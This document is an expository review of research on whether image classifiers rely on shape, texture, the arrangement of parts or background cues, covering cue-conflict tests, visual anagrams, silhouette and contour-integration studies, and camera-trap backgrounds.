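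Geirhos and colleagues also reported practical benefits, which they attributed to the use of shape. A network trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%). Using it in an object detector raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. Training on both collections without fine-tuning lowered the average error score on 15 kinds of image corruption from 76.7 to 69.3.

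However, the network with the 81% shape bias, which was trained only on stylized images, had none of these three advantages. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, its detection score was 70.6 and its corruption score was 77.3. It resisted several other distortions well, including added noise and low contrast, but not blur. More varied training images may explain the improvements better than shape bias does.

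### Data augmentation, objective and architecture

Training on paintings is an unusual remedy for texture bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the parts of ordinary training that cause the bias. They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. One test used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a different, large letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so naming the shape and naming the texture differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

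Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, had the strongest influence. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, enlarged to full size. A crop of a cow's flank shows the hide but not the outline, so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape. Using only central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

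Hermann and colleagues then added several changes one after another. In the table, the answer columns give percentages of all the cue-conflict images.

| Change to ResNet-50's training, cumulative | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colors | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
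| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Changing the training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered views of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary label training. But label training with SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain most of the difference. Architecture also had little effect. A version of ResNet-50 with local attention instead of convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original.

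The networks also encoded more shape information than their answers suggested. A linear probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional maps identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time, where chance was about 6%. For AlexNet, the figures were 78% for shape and 66% for texture. As with the bird classifiers that relied on backgrounds, the encoder represented a lot of information that the final decision did not use.

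More recent work also suggests that the training images affect this preference. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) altered training images to imitate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and color vision develop in children. It reports a shape bias of 85% with all three changes, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 73%, and imitating only that of sharpness gave 41%.

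### Problems with the test images

All these results rely on the cue-conflict images, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the original experiment:

- The texture often includes local shape and color. An image with "chair texture", for example, can contain recognizable pieces of chairs.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A CNN combines evidence from the whole image, so the texture category has an advantage in area.
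- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

The Gram matrix explains the first two faults. It is computed from filters that respond to small parts as well as surface patterns, and it covers the entire image.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

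This affects the human results in the original comparison. A person who cannot tell that a pattern came from a photograph of many clocks is unlikely to answer "clock", even if they are willing to use texture. This may be part of why the people Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape kept choosing it. The human shape bias of 95.9% therefore reflects both a preference for shape and difficulty recognizing the textures.

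### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish the cue a network follows when two cues conflict from the cue it needs in an ordinary photograph. To measure need, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and four alterations:

1. Cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the nine tiles, which disrupts global shape.
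2. Do the same with a 6-by-6 grid, which also disrupts local shape.
3. Smooth out fine detail with a bilateral filter, which blurs surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
4. Remove the color.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The timing followed the original experiment, but participants saw written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows people's and networks' accuracy on the altered images as a share of their accuracy on the unaltered ones.

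| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, labels | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

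Smoothing the images reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while shuffling 36 tiles reduced it by almost three quarters. If the network relied mainly on texture, smoothing should have harmed it most, and shuffling should have had little effect, because the tiles still contain all the fur and scales. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

Global shape still plays only a small role in this result. In an image 224 pixels wide, the nine tiles are about 75 pixels across and the 36 tiles about 37. Either shuffle breaks up an animal's outline, yet the network kept 83% of its accuracy with the larger tiles. It needed pieces big enough to contain a head or a wheel, but those pieces usually didn't have to be in the right places. The network could still label the cow on the beach "cow" from an intact muzzle, even with the outline broken up. The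 result undermines the claim that texture is the shortcut, but not the broader claim that a network can name an object without representing its overall form.

People kept 97% of their accuracy with nine shuffled tiles, so they did not need the arrangement to name these objects either. The large difference between people and the standard network appeared with 36 tiles. Training the same architecture for longer and with more varied augmentation reduced that difference considerably. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since augmentations that cut out or mix parts of images resemble tile shuffling. Not every recent network improved, as EfficientNet's 24% shows.

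The shuffled images also contain artificial borders between tiles. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders from a shuffled 8-by-8 grid onto intact photographs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these images and 7% on the shuffled ones. The borders lower the score but account for only part of the loss.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues used fine detail as a measure of texture and edge structure as a measure of shape. Smoothing left about 52% of the fine detail, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the edge structure. The two percentages are not on a common scale, but the network clearly had plenty of texture left after smoothing. The researchers acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them.

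*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a grid distortion, at levels that made the categories about equally hard to separate. All five ImageNet-trained CNNs lost more accuracy to the blur, which supports a stronger reliance on texture and reverses the conclusion from unmatched alterations. But blur also weakens thin contours, so some of the accuracy loss may come from lost local shape. In measurements by Burgert and colleagues, blur preserved 66% of the edge structure, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter.

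### What the shape-bias ratio hides

Even with perfect images, the formula for shape bias would not measure how well a network recognizes shape or texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it names each ten times as often. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognizing texture and no better at recognizing shape.

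A recent attempt to reduce texture bias illustrates the second point. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) still treat texture bias as inherent to CNNs and add a training penalty to suppress it. On 450 cue-conflict images, their baseline ResNet-50 named the shape 19% of the time and the texture 55% of the time. With their method, both figures were about 30%. The shape bias nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%, but the share of images assigned to neither category also rose, from 26% to 40%. In the augmentation experiments by Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, that share hardly changed while shape answers more than tripled.

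Limiting the possible answers to 16 categories also distorts the results. A network whose top choice among 1,000 categories is "rabbit" may count as answering "cat" because "rabbit" is not on the short list. Kim and colleagues found that CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 categories were available. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. For ResNet-50, however, the ratio rose only from a little under 20% to 22%.

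### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. It has 20 categories with 300 images each. People identify ten of the categories, such as hourglass and clock, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as cheetah and strawberry, mainly by texture. For a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them.

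The main human study had 88 participants, of whom 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the older ones. People recognized 99% of the new shape images and 87% of the new texture images, and agreement among them was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The cues in the new images were much easier for people to recognize than those in the older test.

The new score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking of categories. If that position is r_i for image *i*, the sensitivity to a cue is

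(1/N) · Σ_i 1/r_i,

calculated separately over the *N* shape images and over the texture images. A network that ranks the correct category first, second and hundredth on three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Near misses thus earn partial credit, and a network can score well on both cues.

The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. Adversarial training is meant to protect a network against deceptively altered images, not to teach it shape.

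| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias, older test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

On the new images, the standard network uses shape and texture about equally well. The modern recipe makes it much better at recognizing shape, an improvement the older ratio does not show at all. This agrees with the improvement Burgert and colleagues found with shuffled tiles. Adversarial training produces by far the highest shape bias in the table, even though it makes the network worse at recognizing shape. Stylized-ImageNet improves shape recognition, so the new measure supports the original finding that training can teach a CNN to use shape.

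The new test also helps clarify an old disagreement about whether following shape makes a network more accurate. On cue-conflict images, more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to follow texture more, while comparisons between architectures suggested that more accurate networks follow shape more. Kim and colleagues found that, across 32 versions of ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. Among CNNs with different architectures, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and those with smaller ones more sensitive to texture. This is only a correlation, because these networks also differ in other ways.

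REFINED-BIAS measures something slightly different from the cue-conflict experiment because none of its images makes shape compete with texture. A network could recognize the outline of an hourglass perfectly and still label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the test no longer detected the effects they expected from training methods that encourage the use of shape. They also judged rival tests, including the one by Burgert and colleagues, largely by whether those tests showed the expected effects, which is weaker support for REFINED-BIAS than an independent measure of the cues a network uses would be.

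### The easy cue depends on the kind of image

Most of this research uses photographs of animals and everyday objects. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 separately on five medical collections and five collections of aerial or satellite images. The medical classifiers depended most on color, which is understandable for stained tissue and skin lesions, except on chest X-rays, which have no color. The aerial and satellite classifiers were much more sensitive to smoothing than the object classifiers and less sensitive to tile shuffling. Land types such as farmland and housing have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline.

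The most useful cue varies even among ImageNet categories. By this method, a standard ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 categories, but it depended unusually little on local shape for zebras, corn and stone walls. A single score for a network averages over these differences.

Networks can also take the opposite shortcut, relying on coarse patterns when texture would be more useful. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, split images such as tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground into frequencies, from coarse to fine. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which include shading, background and camera effects, even though the finer patterns were better evidence.

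When the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on test images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. The improvement on ordinary test images is unusual because a shortcut normally works on images from the same source as the training set, but this one reduced accuracy even on those. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy improved by only 0.6%.

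Şirin and colleagues found the same shortcut in some large pretrained encoders, including ones made specifically for tissue slides, so broader training does not always prevent it. Larger models could reduce it, but they were sometimes still much less accurate than small networks trained from scratch without the low frequencies. Networks therefore do not favor texture in general, since even a fabric classifier may rely on lighting instead.

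### Fair comparisons between people and networks

Even a good set of images can give a misleading comparison if people and networks perform different tasks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* recommends that researchers isolate the property they want to study, match the test conditions for people and machines, and distinguish a method that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary. They should also test whether a finding extends to other conditions and avoid assuming that machines solve problems as people do.

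One of its own experiments shows why these checks matter. People and a ResNet-50 had to tell whether a line in a cluttered drawing closed up into a complete shape. People were right 88% of the time and the network almost 100%, but the network's accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers changed the color or thickness of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned to follow the whole line. A BagNet that saw only 33-pixel patches also reached nearly 90%, by detecting the ends of short lines. This showed that the task did not require global shape, but not which cue the ResNet-50 used. The ResNet-50 did not seem to rely on line ends in the same way, because it still succeeded on drawings that defeated the BagNet.

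The cue-conflict experiment met some of these standards. People and networks saw the same images, and the short display and noise mask limited how much extra processing people could do. But people had a lifetime of experience with drawings and partly hidden objects, while most of the networks had seen only labeled photographs. The experiment selected its source photographs using the networks alone, which did not ensure that people could recognize the textures. Burgert and colleagues removed the shape icons but selected most of their photographs by the confidence of a standard ResNet-50, which favors images that suit such networks. A fair set would contain photographs that people and several different networks recognize equally well before any alteration.

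### A measurement that would settle the question

The studies disagree mainly because they remove or combine different amounts of shape and texture. A decisive experiment would weaken each cue in ordinary photographs by small steps and measure how much information about the category remained at each step. Researchers could estimate this by training new classifiers on the altered images and recording their best accuracy. They could then test a network trained on normal photographs and compare how much accuracy it loses on shape-weakened and texture-weakened images that are equally informative.

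Human accuracy measures what people can recognize in an altered image, not how much information about the category remains there, so it would not be a good scale on its own for matching shape and texture cues. In both of Kim and colleagues' tests, people had more trouble naming textures than shapes, so images matched by human performance could leave the networks with more usable texture than shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* comes closest to the required comparison, but its matched test used only one way of weakening each cue.

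An experiment to test whether a CNN prefers texture to shape would need several methods of removing each cue, because blurring away texture also damages contours, and shuffling patches to disrupt shape creates new borders. It would also need to test local and global shape separately and report accuracy over all the categories the network can choose from. If the CNN lost more accuracy without texture than without shape at every matched level of removal and with every method, it would depend more on texture for those categories. If the cue that mattered more changed with the method, the network would have no general preference between the two.

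## Whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts

A network that recognizes a cow by local shapes such as its muzzle and hooves may or may not also use the arrangement of those parts. Convolutional networks from around 2018 seemed to ignore arrangement almost completely. Some newer encoders use it well in one demanding test, but every network in a large comparison from September 2026 was worse than people at recognizing plain silhouettes.

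### Scrambled and rejoined silhouettes

The early evidence came from experiments on AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. In tests where shape competes with texture, a network that follows the texture may still encode the shape but give it less weight. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) called this the latency problem in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* and tried to avoid it by removing the competing cues.

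One test of VGG-19 used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network's top five answers included the correct shape for 7 of the 20 human-made objects but only 1 of the 20 animals. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the 1,000 categories. The network did no better with the textures, which made the top five for 7 of the 40 images, so for most images it identified neither the shape nor the texture.

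The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but they named some plain black silhouettes correctly. Baker and colleagues guessed from this that the networks were using short stretches of contour, and they tested the idea in two ways. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but preserved its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contour locally but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

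The opposite effects make this better evidence than a low score on silhouettes would be. The networks handled one set of strange-looking images and failed on the other, so strangeness alone can't explain the failures. However, the experiment tested only two CNNs, both already a few years old. Baker and colleagues also mention earlier work in which networks named about 40% of silhouettes and were somewhat sensitive to the edge properties that define geons.

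In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), Nicholas Baker and James Elder made a more controlled change. They cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs then faced the opposite way from its head, but nearly every stretch of its outline was intact. This reduced people's accuracy but not the CNNs'. Making the networks' training and architecture more brain-like did not produce the human pattern. Doshi and colleagues criticize the method because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes little and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

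### How a visual anagram works

Doshi and colleagues designed a test using pairs of pictures that differ almost only in how their parts are arranged. A visual anagram consists of 16 square pieces in a 4-by-4 grid. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

A diffusion model makes the pair:

1. The program picks two animals and a random rule for rearranging the 16 pieces.
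2. It starts from noise. At each step, the model estimates which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
3. The program rearranges the same noisy picture by the rule, and the model estimates which noise to remove to make that version look more like an elephant.
4. The program puts the elephant estimate back into the original order, adds it to the wolf estimate and uses the sum to clean the picture slightly.

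If *z* is the noisy picture and Π is the rearrangement, the combined estimate is

ε = ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹ ε(Πz, elephant).

After many steps, every piece has to fit into both animals. The same dark curve might be part of a wolf's back in one picture and an elephant's trunk in the other. The prompts specify a painting in simple black paint on a gray background so that color and surroundings don't reveal the animal.

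The test uses nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Its 72 pairs make 144 pictures. For *N* pairs, the Configural Shape Score is

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i],

where x_i and x′_i are the two pictures in a pair, y_i and y′_i are their correct labels, and the bracket counts as 1 if the classifier *f* names both correctly and 0 otherwise.

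A classifier that adds up cues from separate pieces scores zero, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. Suppose the 16 pieces contribute 7 points to the wolf score and 6 to the elephant score. The totals are the same in any order, so the classifier answers "wolf" for both pictures and gets only one right. Random guessing does slightly better, since it gets both right in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%.

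Local information could still distinguish the two pictures in two ways. Where two pieces meet, they form a small pattern that does not exist in the other picture. The networks also received only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each 256-pixel picture, so cropping removed a strip from a piece at the edge but not from the same piece in the middle. BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, could use both differences but gained little from them. The versions with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5%, or two, one and four pairs out of 72.

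### Scores for 86 models

The 86 trained models covered CNNs, transformers and hybrids. Four of them illustrate how weakly the score follows ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-distillation | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

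The label-trained transformer named both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs and the SigLIP model in 56, although the two have the same basic architecture and are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. This difference is too large to be luck, though with so few pairs a difference of a few points could be. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best models were all transformers trained by self-distillation or on captions, and they came close to the scores of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds followed by a noise pattern.

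It is less clear how much of the gap comes from arrangement. To get a point, a model has to recognize a painted animal as well as use the layout of its pieces. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while SigLIP's web images probably include many paintings and drawings. A model that recognized each picture independently with a probability of 49% would score 24%, whether its errors came from the layout or the style. SigLIP also produced its answers by comparing pictures with written category names, while DINOv2 and most of the others used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The comparison is therefore between whole systems, and the difference cannot be attributed to the training objective alone.

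Comparing networks with the same architecture gives clearer evidence. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, whose painted textures don't help identify the object, greatly raised the networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Score. Adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units had the same result. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

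Doshi and colleagues also found that a network's shape bias can rise without a change to the network. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images, ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as they had from training on stylized images when tested on the original images. Maps of the regions that influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images still highlighted small fragments rather than whole animals. Yet Kim and colleagues, whose REFINED-BIAS test uses contour drawings, found that stylized training did improve shape recognition. Both results make sense if the training teaches a network to use short contours better but not to combine them across the object.

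Models with higher Configural Shape Scores also tended to cope better with noisy images (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias). These correlations don't establish that using the arrangement of parts makes a network robust, because better training could improve both measures for unrelated reasons.

### Blocking communication between patches

In a transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block some of this exchange and measure what the network loses. Doshi and colleagues did this with the DINOv2 model from the table, which divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

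The researchers changed one attention layer at a time, in one of two ways. In the "attend inside" condition, a patch could draw information only from patches within one or two steps of it, counted horizontally and vertically. In the "attend outside" condition, it could draw only from patches farther away. In both conditions, the class token, which the network uses for its answer, could still draw on every patch.

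Limiting patches to their near neighbors in the middle layers sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token. Limiting them to distant patches made little or no difference. Neither restriction mattered as much in the early and late layers. The label-trained ViT-B/16, which scored 23.6%, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues infer that DINOv2 first processes patches locally, reinterprets them in the middle layers using the rest of the image, and then collects the results.

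This experiment is stronger evidence than the score alone because it blocks connections between distant patches and measures the effect on the network's answers. But "distant" here begins only three patches away, or about 42 pixels. An anagram piece is 64 pixels wide, so some of the blocked connections were between patches within the same piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs more than a patch's immediate surroundings, but a region covering a few neighboring pieces, such as the head, might be enough.

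Another analysis compared the models' internal vectors, not their answers, for 60 pairs of pictures of each of three kinds: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on captions that scored 77.8%, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar vectors. Shortly after the middle of the network, the vectors for two wolves made from different pieces became more similar than those for a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces. By the last layers, shared pieces made no difference to the similarity. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces affected similarity more than showing the same animal did, even in the last layer.

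Models with higher Configural Shape Scores tended to produce more similar vectors for pictures of the same animal (a correlation of 0.80) and to be less influenced by shared pieces (−0.70). So the gap between models comes partly from the vectors themselves, not only from how each model turns them into a label. An encoder might still do badly because its training data included few paintings.

### Silhouettes of everyday objects

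A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, suggests the opposite. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, without a recognizable outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small objects side by side, much like the "bottle texture" in the original cue-conflict experiment. This kept the inner details but removed the usual large outline.

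None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. Every network did worse than the people on silhouettes, where only the overall form could identify the object. Südostschweiz attributes this to the networks relying on local details and surface patterns, while the human brain gives priority to the whole.

The range of networks makes the result hard to dismiss as a fault of old CNNs. But a ranking with people on top doesn't show whether a network trails them by two points or fifty, and a fifty-point gap would matter far more to the dispute about arrangement. A silhouette is also an unusual picture for a network trained on photographs. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions that AI systems sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and few others are so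 consistently black and white. A network that makes this mistake with a cat's silhouette may be responding to the picture's style, regardless of what it has encoded about the cat.

### Outlines broken into fragments

A silhouette has a continuous edge, but in many real scenes an object's outline is partly hidden or too faint to see. People fill in the rest by linking fragments that line up, a process psychologists call contour integration. For example, if two short lines point toward each other across a gap, people tend to see them as parts of one edge.

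Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels, in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*. They first used highly fragmented black-and-white versions of the objects. People recognized the objects well even when little of the contour was present, while most of the networks did barely better than chance. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. The same group had reported the main results a year earlier in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*.

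The study also compared line fragments, which have a direction, with fragments that have none. People did better when the fragments had a direction, which suggests that they use direction to join fragments. Networks that showed the same difference were more accurate, and the difference grew with the amount of training data. This weakens the idea that standard networks can't learn to link contours, but it also suggests that they learn to do so very inefficiently with ordinary training.

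In a study of contour integration, Doshi (2025) found that standard CNNs trained for object recognition do not link contours as people do, but can learn to do so through fine-tuning, a more direct form of training. The networks were purely feedforward, meaning that information passes through each layer only once.

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) nevertheless argues that the architecture of feedforward CNNs will keep them biased toward texture, even with more data or augmentation. Kayyam wants architectures that combine information across the whole image and reason about relations. This position fits the low Configural Shape Scores of ResNet-50 and the BagNets, and the fact that transformers have most of the highest scores. The fine-tuned CNNs are evidence against the strongest version of Kayyam's claim. Still, to recognize a cow by its form, a network must both link aligned edges into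 contours and use the positions of those contours relative to one another.

### The same object from another angle

The arrangement of an object's parts in a picture changes when the camera moves, even though the object stays the same. From the front, a cow's head covers part of its body, and from the side the two are next to each other. A network could therefore pass the anagram test by learning the typical layouts of each animal's parts in pictures, without representing the animal's three-dimensional shape.

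ShapeY, a test that Nam, Rios and Mel introduced in 2021, measures this with computer-rendered objects. It takes one view of an object and searches the encoder's vectors for the most similar image, leaving out views of the same object from nearby angles. The encoder succeeds if the best remaining match shows the same object. When views of the same object had to differ by at least 27 degrees in tilt, ResNet-50 matched the wrong object 45% of the time. Unlike a classification test, ShapeY doesn't depend on a final layer, so it measures how the encoder itself groups the views.

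More recent work suggests that networks still handle form differently from people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) added shading and shadows to shapes that otherwise had only an outline and a misleading texture. These cues made networks rely less on texture, and fine-tuning on images with uninformative textures reduced that reliance further. But people benefited mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, where the outline is a poor guide to its form, while networks benefited most at familiar angles. This is probably because shading helps people work out the solid shape, whereas it helps networks match an image to similar ones from training.

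Training on several views seems to change this. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluated networks trained on image sequences from a moving camera and information about the camera's motion. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. So networks can learn three-dimensional shape from images when the training task requires it. The result may not hold for encoders trained on single photographs, or for recognizing an object's category.

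### Why the results can agree

The tests leave different information in the picture, so a network can do well on one and badly on another without contradiction.

| Test | What remains | What a network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled silhouettes | Local contour, with the overall form disrupted | Change its answer when the form changes |
| Visual anagrams | All the pieces, with inner detail | Combine pieces differently in each order |
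| Plain silhouettes | The outline only | Recognize the form without inner detail |
| Fragmented outlines | Separate pieces of contour | Link fragments across gaps |
| ShapeY | A view from another angle | Match the same form across views |

An anagram of a wolf contains dark curves and patches that can serve as eyes, ears and fur when they are in the right places. SigLIP may combine these details well but still have trouble with a wolf's silhouette, which has none of them. Another network might recognize many silhouettes from one distinctive stretch of edge, such as an elephant's trunk, and fail the anagram test. The results with scrambled silhouettes suggest that AlexNet and VGG-19 recognized silhouettes in roughly this way.

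A high anagram score also doesn't mean that a network relies on arrangement when it classifies ordinary photographs. The test is designed so that it can be solved only by using arrangement, but Burgert and colleagues showed with shuffled tiles that arrangement is rarely necessary for ordinary photographs. A network that has learned to use arrangement may therefore still classify them from local parts.

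On this evidence, the claim by Baker and colleagues that networks have no access to global shape holds for the CNNs they tested but not for the best current encoders. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP combine information over distances that BagNets cannot cover, and DINOv2's answers depend on this. It is still unclear why even modern networks do worse than people on silhouettes. These encoders may represent form in general but have been trained on too few silhouettes for that representation to affect their answers. Or they may represent only the arrangement of familiar inner details and never have learned to use the outline by itself.

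### Anagrams without inner detail

An experiment could distinguish between these readings by using anagrams made from silhouettes. The same 16 pieces, each containing only solid black and white areas, would form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. People would view the pairs first, and the researchers would keep only those in which both animals are easy to recognize. They would then test the networks on these pairs and on painted anagrams of the same animals.

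To remove the effect of unfamiliar style, the researchers would train a small classifier on each frozen encoder's vectors, using ordinary silhouettes of the nine animals and no anagrams. They would test it on new ordinary silhouettes, then on the anagrams. If SigLIP then named both animals in most silhouette pairs, its encoder must already have represented the form, and its earlier trouble with silhouettes would lie mainly in how the system turned the encoder's vectors into an answer. If it named the ordinary silhouettes but not the anagrams, it would be recognizing the animals from pieces of edge, as the older CNNs seemed to do. If it failed on both, the small classifier would have been unable to recover the form from the encoder's vectors, though a more powerful one might succeed.

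The same images would allow a better version of the attention experiment, which blocked all connections longer than two patches. The researchers could instead block only the connections between different anagram pieces, first between neighboring pieces and then between those farther apart. If the score fell only when neighboring pieces could not exchange information, the network would be using the arrangement within parts such as the head. If it also fell when only pieces at opposite ends of the animal could not exchange information, the network would be using the layout of the whole body.

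## What happens when backgrounds and other accidental cues change

Fur, outline and the arrangement of parts are features of the object. A photograph also contains cues outside the object, such as the field behind a cow, a photographer's watermark or the faint traces a camera leaves in the pixels. Such a cue is accidental if it correlates with the label only because of how the images were collected. To find out whether a network depends on the cue, researchers have to break that correlation.

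### Animals at new camera locations

The camera-trap study *Recognition in Terra Incognita* used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from the American Southwest. The researchers trained a CNN on images from ten of the 20 cameras, then tested it on images those cameras had taken on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the difference.

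Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, cut the error rates to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The background is therefore only part of the problem. Some of it remains inside the crop, and locations also differ in lighting, camera angle and equipment, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash.

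### Objects on swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, a dog appeared on the background of another dog photograph, and in the other, on a background from a random category. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

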